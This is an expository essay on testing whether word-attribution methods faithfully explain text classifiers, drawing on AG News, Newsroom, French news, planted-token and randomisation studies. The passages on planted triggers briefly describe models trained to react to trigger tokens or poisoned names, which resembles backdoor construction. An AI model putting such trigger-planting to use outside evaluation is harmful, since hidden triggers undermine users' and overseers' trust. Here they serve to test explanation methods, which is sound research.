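For AG News, Shende and colleagues removed stop words, selected 2,000 words with a chi-square test and trained machines with 8,000 rules each. They compared the standard training rule with new ones based on a loss function, a formula for how wrong the predictions are. Over ten runs, the standard rule reached an average accuracy of 88.94%, and a loss called cross entropy reached 89.74%. The difference is about 61 of the 7,600 test items. (A variant of cross entropy reached 90.38%.) The word lists differed far more:

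| Class | Words | Standard rule | Cross entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sci/Tech | nasdaq | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Sci/Tech | nasa | −0.59 | 1.00 |
| Sports | analyst, device, phone, crm | 0.79 to 0.90 | – |
| Sports | coach | 0.10 | highest |
| Business | najaf, falluja, mosque, insurgency | 0.66 to 0.90 | – |
| Business | economy, treasury | negative | highest |

Shende and colleagues conclude that the new training rules give richer and more accurate interpretations. "Accurate" could mean two things, because the standard machine may have learned odd rules that the list shows correctly, or sensible rules that the list summarises badly.

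There is some evidence that the machines learned odd rules. Under the standard training rule, accuracy on AG News peaked after a few passes through the data and then declined on both the training and the test items. Shende and colleagues see this decline as a degradation of the model itself, and the word lists come from the machines after 100 passes, when accuracy was already past its peak. Odd rules about rare words would also reduce accuracy very little. "Crm", a kind of business software, probably occurs in very few items, so a machine that counted it towards Sports would rarely misclassify an item because of it.

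"Nasdaq" isn't particularly odd under Sci/Tech. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) describes an expert examining a classifier's mistakes on AG News. The classifier confused Business and Sci/Tech most often, and many of the confused Business items were about technology companies. The dataset's labels overlap in the same way. In Hugging Face's *ag news error analysis*, a report on falling profits at AU Optronics, a flat-panel maker, is labeled Sci/Tech.

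The Iraqi place names are harder to explain this way. "Iraq" and "baghdad" were among the words that best separated World from the other classes, so a machine that really counted "najaf" and "falluja" strongly towards Business should mislabel many World items, unless other words in those items outweighed them.

The summary could also be at fault, because it comes from the rules alone and ignores the articles. Apart from a final rescaling and averaging over the ten runs, the score of word $f$ for class $i$ is essentially

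$$S_i(f) = \sum_k w_{ik}\,(p_{kf} - n_{kf})$$

where $p_{kf}$ is 1 if rule $k$ requires the word and $n_{kf}$ is 1 if it requires the word's absence. A rule counts in full whether it applies to thousands of articles or to none.

Suppose six rules each have a weight of 1 for Sci/Tech and require both "nasdaq" and "mosque", which never occur in the same article. A seventh rule requires only "nasdaq" and has a weight of −2. The summary gives "nasdaq" a score of $6 - 2 = 4$, so the word appears to count towards Sci/Tech. But the first six rules never apply, so "nasdaq" lowers the Sci/Tech vote by 2 in every article that contains it.

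Tsetlin machines can learn such rules in training. When a rule wrongly supports a class, the usual correction adds conditions that the current article doesn't meet, so that the rule no longer applies to it. Most of the 2,000 words are missing from any short news item, so a Business rule that wrongly applies to a football report may acquire "najaf" as a condition. The summary then counts the word as support for Business, although it was added to stop the rule from applying to the football report. The new training rules use the same kind of correction, so this can't fully explain why only the standard machine's lists look odd.

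One could test which explanation is right by calculating the Sci/Tech vote with and without "nasdaq" for every test article that contains it, then averaging how much the word adds to the vote. If the average is clearly positive, the machine did learn to count "nasdaq" towards Sci/Tech. If it is zero or negative, the summary is misleading, as in the example, where the average would be −2. For rare words such as "najaf", it would also help to insert the word into articles that lack it. The votes can be calculated exactly, so the experiment doesn't require an attribution method. It should include the machines with the sensible lists, because a summary can also make odd rules look sensible.

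The same paper has topical lists for classes that the classifier never recognises. Shende and colleagues also trained machines on texts labelled with 28 emotions. "Die", "mourn" and "RIP" led the list for grief under every training rule, but the machines with the new rules had an F1 score of zero for grief in the test. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of cases found. Only 0.18% of the texts were labelled with grief. The list may still be faithful, because these machines assign an emotion only if its total vote is above zero, and "mourn" may raise the vote for grief without bringing it above zero. So even a topical and faithful list doesn't show that the classifier can recognise the class.

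### "Boston" as a business word

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did find traces of a publisher in an earlier check, *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*. They took 10,000 articles for each of five categories from the Newsroom collection and labelled them by their web addresses. Their BERT-based classifiers were about 92% accurate.

They scored words by attention, the weights with which a network combines its internal vectors for the individual words into one vector for the article. To score word $w$ for class $l$, they added up its attention weights $\alpha_t$ over the set $D_l$ of training articles that the classifier had assigned to that class. They then divided by the word's count $n(w)$ in all training articles plus a constant $\gamma$:

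$$s_l(w) = \frac{\sum_{x \in D_l}\;\sum_{t:\,x_t = w}\alpha_t}{n(w)+\gamma}$$

This holds down both stop words and rare words. Attention weights are never negative, so the score has no sign.

The Sports list began with "quarterback", "coach", "basketball" and "baseball". The Business list began with "inc", "corp", "boston" and "massachusetts", and also contained "cambridge" and "somerville", two cities next to Boston. Shi and colleagues checked the data and found that many business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. In one, about a Boston investment firm, "boston" received the most attention. That article ended with a notice for subscribers to the newspaper's website.

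Shi and colleagues treat this as a bias in the training data, much as Ribeiro and colleagues treated "Posting". They didn't test the classifier with "boston" removed, but they did run a more general check by building a second classifier from the word scores alone. Using only the five words with the most attention in each test article, it matched the original classifier's predictions on 84.36% of articles. They conclude that the listed words are important to the predictions.

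But two reasonably accurate classifiers have to agree on most articles. Shi and colleagues also trained a simple convolutional network that was 90.18% accurate on the same data, while the attention-based classifier was 92.14% accurate. Even if the two never made a mistake on the same article, they would disagree on $9.82 + 7.86 = 17.68$% of articles and agree on the other 82.32%. The convolutional network did not use the attention scores, so agreement of 84.36% is little evidence that those scores describe how the attention-based classifier works.

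### Topic or publisher in French news

*FrenchNews-7* (Sobhy, 2026) used top words to argue that a classifier did not rely on publishers. The collection contains 87,637 articles from 13 French news outlets, each labelled with the newsroom desk responsible for it, such as Sport, Politique or Économie. The labels come from the articles' web addresses when these name a desk, and from a language model for the remaining 27.8%. The main classifier, a fine-tuned version of the French language model CamemBERT, has an accuracy of 86.0%.

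Recognising the publisher could help such a classifier because outlets cover different topics. When Sobhy applied the classifier to another 1.94 million articles, it assigned 36.4% of those in the *JDD*, a weekly, to domestic politics, and only 2.3% of those in the regional newspaper *Ouest-France* to international news. *Le Monde* supplies 37.8% of the labelled collection.

To find out what the classifier attends to, Sobhy ran integrated gradients on 199 test articles, with a baseline of zeros and 50 steps along the line, and listed the top ten tokens for each class. The examples given in the text all fit their classes:

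| Class | Tokens among the top ten |
| --- | --- |
| Culture & Loisirs | festival, culture, patrimoine (heritage) |
| Politique | président, gouvernement, macron |
| Sport | football, match, psg (the club Paris Saint-Germain) |
| Sciences & Technologies | artificielle, intelligence, nasa |
| Économie | euros, sncf (the state railway), économie |

No list contained part of a publisher's web address, a section heading or a byline. Sobhy takes this as evidence that the classifier relies on the topic.

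The scores had no sign. Integrated gradients gives a score to every component of a token's vector, and Sobhy added up their absolute values:

$$A_t = \sum_d |a_{t,d}|$$

A token can therefore top the Sport list even if it counted against Sport or had no overall effect. The scores also no longer add up to the change in the classifier's output. Summing over articles then favours frequent tokens, so one might expect "de" and "la" to rank highest. Sobhy describes no stop-word filter that would explain their absence.

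The sample was also small. Sciences & Technologies makes up 4.8% of the collection, so its list probably comes from about ten articles, and one long report on a space mission might be enough to put "nasa" on it.

The masking check has a bigger problem, because it changed almost none of the text. Sobhy masked bylines, section headings and publishers' web addresses in the same 199 articles and ran the classifier again. No class's F1 score changed, but only four tokens were masked, or 0.004% of the text. At least 195 articles were unchanged, so their predictions could not change. Sobhy acknowledges that the small number of masked tokens limits the weight of this result.

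The four tokens also weaken the argument based on the lists. The sample had about 100,000 tokens, and a publisher marker that occurs once or twice has almost no chance of outscoring "football" when scores are summed over articles. Almost any attribution method, even one that scored tokens at random, would have produced lists without such markers. "Boston" could reach the Newsroom list because it was common in the articles.

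A classifier might also recognise a publisher by its style, such as typical phrases or the way its reports begin, which a list of ten words would hardly reveal. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It compresses a language model's representations of texts into a few on-off features without using labels. With 16 features for AG News, about six were on for a typical item. To interpret a feature or combination of features, Iacus and Qi read the documents it selects, as one would read top words. In a corpus mixed from several collections, the most frequent combinations mainly identified the collection a text came from. Such collections probably differ much more than newspapers do, so this result only weakly suggests that style matters in news classification.

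The tests on other outlets are better evidence for Sobhy's view than the word lists. Sobhy collected 2,100 articles, 300 for each class, from *Libération*, BFMTV, *Le Nouvel Obs* and Franceinfo, none of which had supplied training articles. The average F1 score over the classes was 0.799, compared with 0.847 on the outlets used in training. A classifier that relied mainly on recognising the 13 publishers would have done much worse, since guessing would get only one article in seven right. Mistral Small 3.2, a general language model given only descriptions of the classes, scored 0.775, so an article's content seems to be enough for most of these decisions.

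The cause of the drop from 0.847 to 0.799 is less clear. The classifier may have lost some help from familiar publishers, but the mix of classes was also different, and outlets don't all divide articles between desks in the same way. The classifier found only 51.7% of the Économie articles. A person who labelled 40 of these without seeing the outlet or the web address agreed with the publisher's label on 22.

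Sobhy also trained a classifier on far fewer *Le Monde* articles, matching the number from the next largest outlet. It scored 0.802 on the new outlets, practically the same as before, so the large share of *Le Monde* articles did little harm to the original classifier's performance there. The original classifier might still use the newspaper's style when it classifies articles from *Le Monde* itself. One could test this by rewriting some of those articles in another outlet's style, keeping the facts the same, and checking whether the labels change.

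## Tests in which the decisive words are known in advance

In a known-answer test, the researcher builds the data so that an accurate classifier must use certain words, confirms that the trained classifier does use them, and then checks whether the attribution method ranks them first. Nobody has to guess which words the classifier relied on, as someone did in most of the earlier checks. The test also doesn't depend on how the words look to a reader, so it avoids the confirmation bias that *AttributionLab* (2023) describes in judging explanations by human intuition.

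### Newsgroup messages made of mixed sentences

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, came closest to a controlled version of the top-word check. They trained five neural networks on 20 Newsgroups, cut the test messages into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them again in groups of ten. One of these hybrid documents has a sentence about Armenians next to others about cars and religious faith. The network assigns the hybrid to one of the twenty newsgroups, and the attribution method scores every word for that newsgroup. The method gets a hit if its top word comes from a message of the newsgroup that the network chose:

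$$\text{hit} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y(t^*) = f(X)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad t^* = \arg\max_t a_t$$

Here $f(X)$ is the newsgroup the network predicts for hybrid $X$, $a_t$ is the score of the word in position $t$, and $y(t)$ is the newsgroup this word came from. For 14% to 20% of the hybrids, the network predicted a newsgroup that none of the sentences came from. Poerner and colleagues discarded these hybrids, leaving a little over 3,000 per network.

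Two of the networks, a GRU and an LSTM, read a text word by word and carry a memory along. The QGRU and QLSTM are relatives of these that do part of the work by convolution, and the CNN is a convolutional network like that of Arras and colleagues. The table gives the share of hits:

| Attribution method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 45% | 47% | 25% | 33% | 79% |
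| Gradient times input | 79% | 76% | 59% | 72% | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% | 68% | 60% | 68% | 89% |
| Occlusion of single words | 78% | 73% | 60% | 77% | 82% |
| Relevance propagation | 82% | 83% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| LIMSSE | 85% | 87% | 83% | 86% | 89% |
| Random word | 20% | 19% | 22% | 22% | 21% |

LIMSSE is the researchers' own variant of LIME, which tests short runs of one to six neighbouring words instead of scattered words. Gradient length ignores the gradient's direction and ranks words in the same order as sensitivity analysis. Arras and colleagues could not distinguish sensitivity analysis's word lists from those of relevance propagation, but they used a convolutional network, and on that type of network gradient length and relevance propagation are ten points apart in this test. On the LSTM, gradient length barely beats choosing a random word, while relevance propagation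 scores 79%. Anyone who had approved sensitivity analysis because its lists looked good on the convolutional network, and then used it on the LSTM, would have been badly misled.

The hybrid test resembles the top-word check because it uses real words from a topic dataset, and the method passes if the top word belongs to the class. It is harder to pass because about four fifths of the words in a hybrid come from other newsgroups, while in an ordinary sports message a method can hardly miss the topic. It is also fairer when the top word is one that a person might not consider relevant. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the corpus, 11 of them in sci.electronics, so a classifier has probably learned to use it. A person who marked the relevant words in one of the messages containing the name left it out, but it would count as a hit in the hybrid test.

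The test still assumes that the network's evidence lies in the sentences from the chosen newsgroup, which can be wrong. For example, the word "god" in a sentence from the atheism group might have made the network choose Christianity. Poerner and colleagues admit such exceptions and advise taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt", but they think the comparison between methods still holds.

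The hybrid test has another gap, which matters more here. It catches methods that can't tell one class from another, but not methods that merely follow the statistics of the data. A method that used only the network's answer, and gave the top score to the word in the hybrid most typical of the newsgroup the network chose, judged by word counts, would probably do very well.

### Planted tokens

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made the decisive words themselves. They took short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments, all with two classes, and added tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that occurred nowhere in the original texts. They planted them according to three rules:

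- **Single token.** "#0" means class 0 and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context.** The same, but only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the class.

To plant a rule, they copied random texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and labeled each copy according to the rule, regardless of its topic. This made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not determine the label.

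They then confirmed that the networks used the tokens. On test texts that all contained the planted rule, every network was at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, no better than guessing, so nothing else in those texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, the average loss of accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points.

To score an attribution method, they used precision at $k$, with the planted tokens of each text as the reference list and $k$ as their number, one or two. On the short film reviews, the results were:

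| Attribution method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
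| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

So gradient length, the worst method on the newsgroup hybrids, is the best for BERT. Its precision there was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, and never below 0.87. On the LSTM it is good at finding single tokens, but its precision for the two-token rules was 0.50, so it typically found only one token of the pair. Gradient times input shows the opposite pattern. It always found single tokens in the LSTM on all three datasets, but its precision fell to 0.35 for tokens in context in the long reviews. These figures come from one training run per network, so the small differences may not mean much.

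Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For single tokens in the long reviews, integrated gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.99 when the baseline was BERT's mask token, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with the token BERT uses to pad short texts. Sobhy made the lists for French news using integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, on a close relative of BERT. Sobhy added up the scores differently, so the 0.59 doesn't apply to those lists. Still, it would be worth planting a token before concluding much from the absence of publishers' names in them.

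Gradient length has no sign, however, so even on BERT it can't supply a list of the words that favour Sports.

### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

If a classifier can predict the label from the rest of the text, it may ignore a planted token, and a faithful method will then rank that token low. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) therefore scrambles the labels first, keeping each one with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise, so that no classifier can expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$ from the original text. With $r = 0.5$ this limit is 50%, and any accuracy above that must come from what the researchers plant afterwards.

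In one experiment they gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The network learned this with over 97% accuracy. They measured how much of the attribution fell on the set $F$ of articles:

$$\text{Share}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

This figure should be close to 100%. With the network's attention weights as scores, it was 8.6%, barely above the 7.9% of all words that were articles. Shi and colleagues also built their Newsroom lists from attention weights, and this result gives little reason to trust such lists without other evidence.

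In a harder version, only the grammatical articles in one half of each review carried information, and the rest were random. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average over eleven training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In one run they received all of it, so a researcher who had trained only that network would have concluded that attention works.

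Networks that first select a few words and then classify from those words alone did better. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly in the easy version, but in the harder one they also selected articles that carried no information.

A faithful top-word list for the positive beer reviews would start with "the", unless a stop-word filter had deleted it.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a classifier can use the absence of a planted feature. If a token occurs only in Sports items, a classifier may label an item Business partly because the token is missing, and a method that scores only the words in the text cannot credit that absence. They recommend a "dry run" before using an attribution method on a real model, in which one trains another model that is guaranteed to use certain features and checks whether the method finds them.

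### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all these tests the researcher knows what to look for, but a developer reading a top-word list usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group so that a network would learn to use the tag instead of the bones.

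To confirm the reliance, they added the tag to images that the network had put in other groups. The network counted as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these images switched to the tagged group, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

The attribution methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it in normal networks, which didn't, so an eye-catching feature can receive attribution without having any influence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the tag and unrelated images score near 0, integrated gradients scored 0.67 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.46 for a normal one.

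They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who had not been warned about shortcuts gave it a median rating of 4 without explanations. With gradient-based heat maps, the median was 3, the midpoint of the scale, whether or not people had been warned. The median fell to 2 only when people had been warned and were shown explanations from a method that tests for a concept named by the user.

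In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured this differently and concluded that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. Words are probably also a more favourable case than images. Ribeiro and colleagues' volunteers removed words like "Posting" without being told which words were misleading. A pooled list also covers thousands of texts, so a common shortcut has many chances to appear. But the false alarms are a reason for caution with text as well. "Reuters" may be on a list just because it is conspicuous, and the only way to find out is to compare the classifier with one known to ignore the word.

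### Newer models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, applied the test to GPT-2, a language model that generates text. They put one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, altering about 0.3% of the training reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name planted in negative reviews. They compared the attribution scores of the planted name with those of a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did, and so did the researchers' own method, which traces the output of certain parts of the network back to the words.

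*XAI-Units* (2025) reports on a larger language model trained to react to a trigger token. One version reacts more reliably than the other, at the price of doing worse on other tasks. A score of 1 is the best possible:

| Attribution method | Reliable version | Other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) | 0.135 | 0.013 |
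| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The right-hand column shows why it is important to confirm that the model uses the trigger token. If the model often does not react to the trigger, a faithful method should often give the trigger no credit, so these low scores may be due more to the model than to the methods.

Researchers still use planted rules. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026) used them to test LIME and KernelSHAP on six decision models. KernelSHAP and a variant of it ranked single triggers about equally well, and the variant did better only on interactions between pairs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, calls Bastings and colleagues' protocol important because words marked by people cannot show what a model relies on.

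Some of the older rankings have held. LIME was at least as good as integrated gradients on BERT for every planted rule, and it was ahead again on GPT-2 and on the model with the trigger. Occlusion's scores have varied more, from 60% on the LSTM with newsgroup hybrids to a perfect score where one token determines the output. Gradient length did best on BERT, but whether it would do as well on a current model is unknown. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by today's standards, so there is little evidence on large models. I expect the best method to change again with the next kind of network, as it did between the LSTM and BERT.

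### Are planted tokens too strange or too easy?

The main objection to these tests is that "#0" is nothing like the words a news classifier normally uses. A network may treat a text containing such a token as a special case, and an attribution method that does badly on that text might do better on ordinary text. Or the token may be too easy to find, because it decides the label by itself, while a real classifier adds up small contributions from many words.

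Bastings and colleagues scattered single tokens in ordinary texts, partly to make them less exceptional. Other researchers avoid invented tokens and use ordinary words as clues, such as "the" or, in film reviews, actors' names. Eshuijs and colleagues also made the clue less reliable. Even when a name went with its class only 80% of the time and was in just 0.1% of the training reviews, accuracy on reviews of the opposite class fell by 4%.

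In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" also appears with "He" and "his". The versions differ only in their gendered words, so a classifier trained to tell them apart can learn only from those words. They found that attribution methods picked out these words better when training had also adjusted BERT's word embeddings, even though the classifiers were about equally accurate.

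This gain is hard to interpret. BERT may have learned links between gender and other words during pretraining. If the classifier still uses them, a method that highlights "heart" is faithful, but *GECOBench* counts it as wrong. *GECOBench* takes the same position as Haufe and colleagues, that scores should follow the statistical link between word and label.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test whether classifiers use clues already in the data. In a collection of sentence pairs, "never" often goes with the label "contradiction", but that doesn't show that a given classifier uses it. They have one language model rewrite texts to remove a clue while keeping the meaning, have another check the result, and measure how far the probability of the label falls. Of ten clues, BERT relied on nine and a related model, RoBERTa, on six, although both had learned from the same data. A faithful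 attribution method should therefore produce different word lists for the two models, which word counts from the data can't do. Clues confirmed this way would make good known answers for testing attribution methods.

A test can instead give up realism for certainty. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes four networks whose weights the researcher set by hand, so it was known exactly how they worked. All five attribution methods produced wrong explanations for them. The tasks used artificial languages, though, which are even further from news than "#0" is.

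Planted tokens may be too easy to find, which mostly makes good results less convincing. A method that finds "#0" may still fail on a classifier that relies a little on each of 2,000 words. But if a method misses a single word that determines the classifier's output, it is unlikely to do better on more realistic text.

### A planted token in AG News

A trial run for AG News needs two classifiers, one that relies on a planted word and one that is unaffected by it. The planted word should be one unrelated to sport, such as the made-up "velm".

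1. Insert "velm" at a random position in 24,000 of the 30,000 Sports training items.
2. Copy 2,000 items from each of the other three classes, insert "velm" and label the copies Sports. The originals stay in the data under their old labels, so "velm" is the only difference between each pair. Without this step, the classifier could ignore the word, because Sports items contain plenty of other clues.
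3. Train classifier A on the resulting 126,000 items.
4. Train classifier B on the original 120,000 items with "velm" in 7,500 items of each class. It sees the word 30,000 times, as often as A does, but learns that it means nothing.
5. Insert "velm" into the 5,700 test items from World, Business and Sci/Tech. A should now call nearly all of them Sports, and B hardly any. Adebayo and colleagues' limits of 85% and 10% would do.

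These 5,700 items are also the strictest test of the attribution method. In a Business item with "velm", few other words suggest Sports, so "velm" should have the highest Sports score for classifier A. With about 40 words per item, random scores would put it first about 2.5% of the time.

For the top-word lists, take the normal test set, insert "velm" into 1,520 of the 1,900 Sports items and pool each classifier's scores by the same rule. A still needs ordinary sports words for the items without "velm", so its faithful list should contain both kinds:

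| Kind of method | Sports list for A | Sports list for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | velm, coach, season, cup | coach, season, cup, team |
| Favours topical words | coach, season, cup, team | coach, season, cup, team |
| Follows word counts in these articles, or favours unusual tokens | velm, coach, season, cup | velm, coach, season, cup |

A reader who didn't know about the planting would give the topical method a perfect score and deduct a point from the faithful one for "velm". The test needs classifier B because, with A alone, the faithful method would look the same as one that counts words.

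The pooling rule needs to be chosen with care. Weighting by rarity in Wikipedia would push "velm" up both lists. A rule based on occlusion might push it down A's list, since A would still label a Sports item containing "coach" as Sports after "velm" is removed. In that case, the results on the 5,700 other items are the better guide.

Training each classifier several times would be sensible, because attention varied so much between runs on the beer reviews. One could then repeat the test with "velm" in only 1% of the Sports items, with an ordinary word such as "meanwhile", and with a pair of words that matter only when both appear. Testing many methods, including some deliberately unfaithful ones, would also provide measured pass rates to replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation.

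## Running the same check on untrained and scrambled models

In the "velm" trial, classifier B serves as the comparison because nothing in its training would lead it to use the planted word. An easier comparison, which needs no planted word, is to run the same attribution method and pooling rule on a network that has learned nothing about the topics. If the resulting word lists are as topical as the trained classifier's, the topical words don't come from what the classifier learned.

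A randomisation control compares the trained network with one that has random weights or was trained on shuffled labels. Many researchers call this control a "sanity check", a phrase that other people use for a quick look at the top words. The technical use goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised the control because they distrusted quick looks.

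### Two tests from image classification

Adebayo and colleagues studied methods that highlight the parts of an image a network relied on. In their weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the highlights before and after. In their label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images. If a method describes what a network has learned, its highlights should change a great deal in both tests.

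The plain gradient passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients and gives cleaner pictures, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any network. (For news, the nearest equivalent is a program that counts words.)

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their highlights still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network was randomized, because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, which contains the bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation between the rankings before and after randomization fell to about zero almost immediately.

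### Trained and untrained text classifiers

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports two tests on text classifiers. Three of the four datasets were labelled by sentiment: 4,846 financial news headlines, 9,613 sentences from film reviews and 50,000 whole film reviews. The fourth contained 397,907 short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions. Each classifier had a pretrained encoder, which turns the text into vectors, and a small head on top, which picks the label. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each.

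For each of the 16 pairs of dataset and encoder, they made three networks:

1. a trained classifier;
2. a second classifier with the same training but different random starting weights in the head;
3. an "untrained" classifier, made by giving the head of the first one random weights.

They then took the top-scoring quarter of the tokens in a text, $A$ for one network and $B$ for another, and measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity:

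$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In a text of 20 tokens, each set has five. If the sets share three tokens, the similarity is 3/7, or 43%. Two random quarters of a long text would have a similarity of about 1/7, or 14%. These are the averages over the 16 pairs:

| Attribution method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 67% | 64% |
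| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

The two trained classifiers agreed on the label of 88% to 98% of the texts, and Zafar and colleagues compared their scores only on those texts. With gradient length, putting random weights in the head changed the top tokens no more than retraining did. KernelSHAP did much better, with less overlap for the untrained classifier than for the retrained one in 15 of the 16 pairs. In the remaining pair, the overlap with the untrained classifier was 85%, probably because that network gave every film review the same label. Without this pair, the average overlap with the untrained classifier falls from 29% to 25%.

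One of their examples is a headline about a 50% fall in Nokia's share price. Gradient length ranked the same eight tokens highest for the trained and untrained classifiers: "nokia", "shares", "euros", "down", "hit", "friday", a comma and a full stop. Without the punctuation, these would look quite good in a list of top words for Business. But the classifiers' task was to judge sentiment, and the untrained one's head hadn't learned to do that.

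However, only the head of these "untrained" networks was random. The encoder had already learned from a large amount of text, and the researchers sometimes trained its last two layers on the task as well. The figures for the biographies may also be based on few texts, because the untrained networks got only 1% to 3% of the professions right and so can rarely have agreed with the trained ones.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, got nearly the opposite result for integrated gradients. They trained BERT on film-review sentences and randomised it from the head downwards. The similarity between the old and new scores dropped to around zero as soon as the head was random. They tested only about ten sentences, but the results most likely differ because they kept the sign of the scores and Zafar and colleagues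 did not. Suppose a word's vector has two components, which score 0.6 and 0.2 before randomisation and −0.6 and −0.2 after it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues added the component scores, so the word's score would go from 0.8 to −0.8. Zafar and colleagues took the length of the vector of scores, which would be 0.63 both times. They chose the length because signed scores had mostly done worse when they deleted the top words from trained classifiers. KernelSHAP's scores are also signed, which may explain some of its lead.

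Attention-based scores also seem to change with the head. In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), the overlap averaged 36% between ordinary trained classifiers and 20% between a trained and an untrained one. A training procedure designed to make explanations more stable raised the overlap between trained classifiers to 49% but left the overlap with an untrained one at 20%.

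### Agreement between trained models is not enough

Some papers report only how well an attribution method agrees across retrained models. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compares ten copies of BERT trained from different seeds. Rankings from a new method, ALTI, are more alike across the copies than those from gradient methods, and the paper counts this in ALTI's favour. But a program that ignored the model and counted words would give identical rankings for all ten, so high agreement is a good sign only if the overlap with an untrained model is low.

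Models trained separately can even give similar scores to words that don't matter. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 copies of RoBERTa on ten-word sentences, changing only the random seed. Sentences of one class always contained "John", while those of the other had a random word in its place, so no particular word marked the second class. Yet when they scored the words of that second class by relevance propagation, one model's scores typically correlated at about 0.7 with the average of the others, compared with about 0 for random scores. The highest scores tended to fall at the start and end of the sentence and near the replaced word, so the similarity seems to come more from the positions of the words than from the words themselves.

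Units longer than words may be more stable. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that sentence scores did better than token scores on both randomisation tests, but sentence scores can't give a list of top words.

### A topical list from random scores

The Nokia headline is a single text. A top-word list goes through several more steps, and topical words can enter at each of them.

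Pretrained word vectors are one way topic words can get into an untrained classifier's top words. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both multiply gradients by the word's vector, so a word with a long vector tends to get a large score even when the gradient is random. Pretraining also gives related words similar vectors, so a random head that responds to "coach" will probably respond to "season" too.

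The later steps don't need a network at all. Suppose a program gives each word a random score between 0 and 1 in every article that contains it. There are 1,000 Sports and 1,000 Business articles. The program adds up the scores over the articles of one class and multiplies the sum by a Wikipedia rarity weight like Hou and Castanon's. With invented counts, the average results are:

| Word | Sports articles | Business articles | Share of Wikipedia articles | Rarity weight | Sports score | Business score |
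| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| said | 900 | 900 | 20% | 1.61 | 724 | 724 |
| new | 150 | 150 | 50% | 0.69 | 52 | 52 |
| team | 140 | 15 | 10% | 2.30 | 161 | 17 |
| season | 120 | 10 | 8% | 2.53 | 152 | 13 |
| coach | 30 | 3 | 1% | 4.61 | 69 | 7 |
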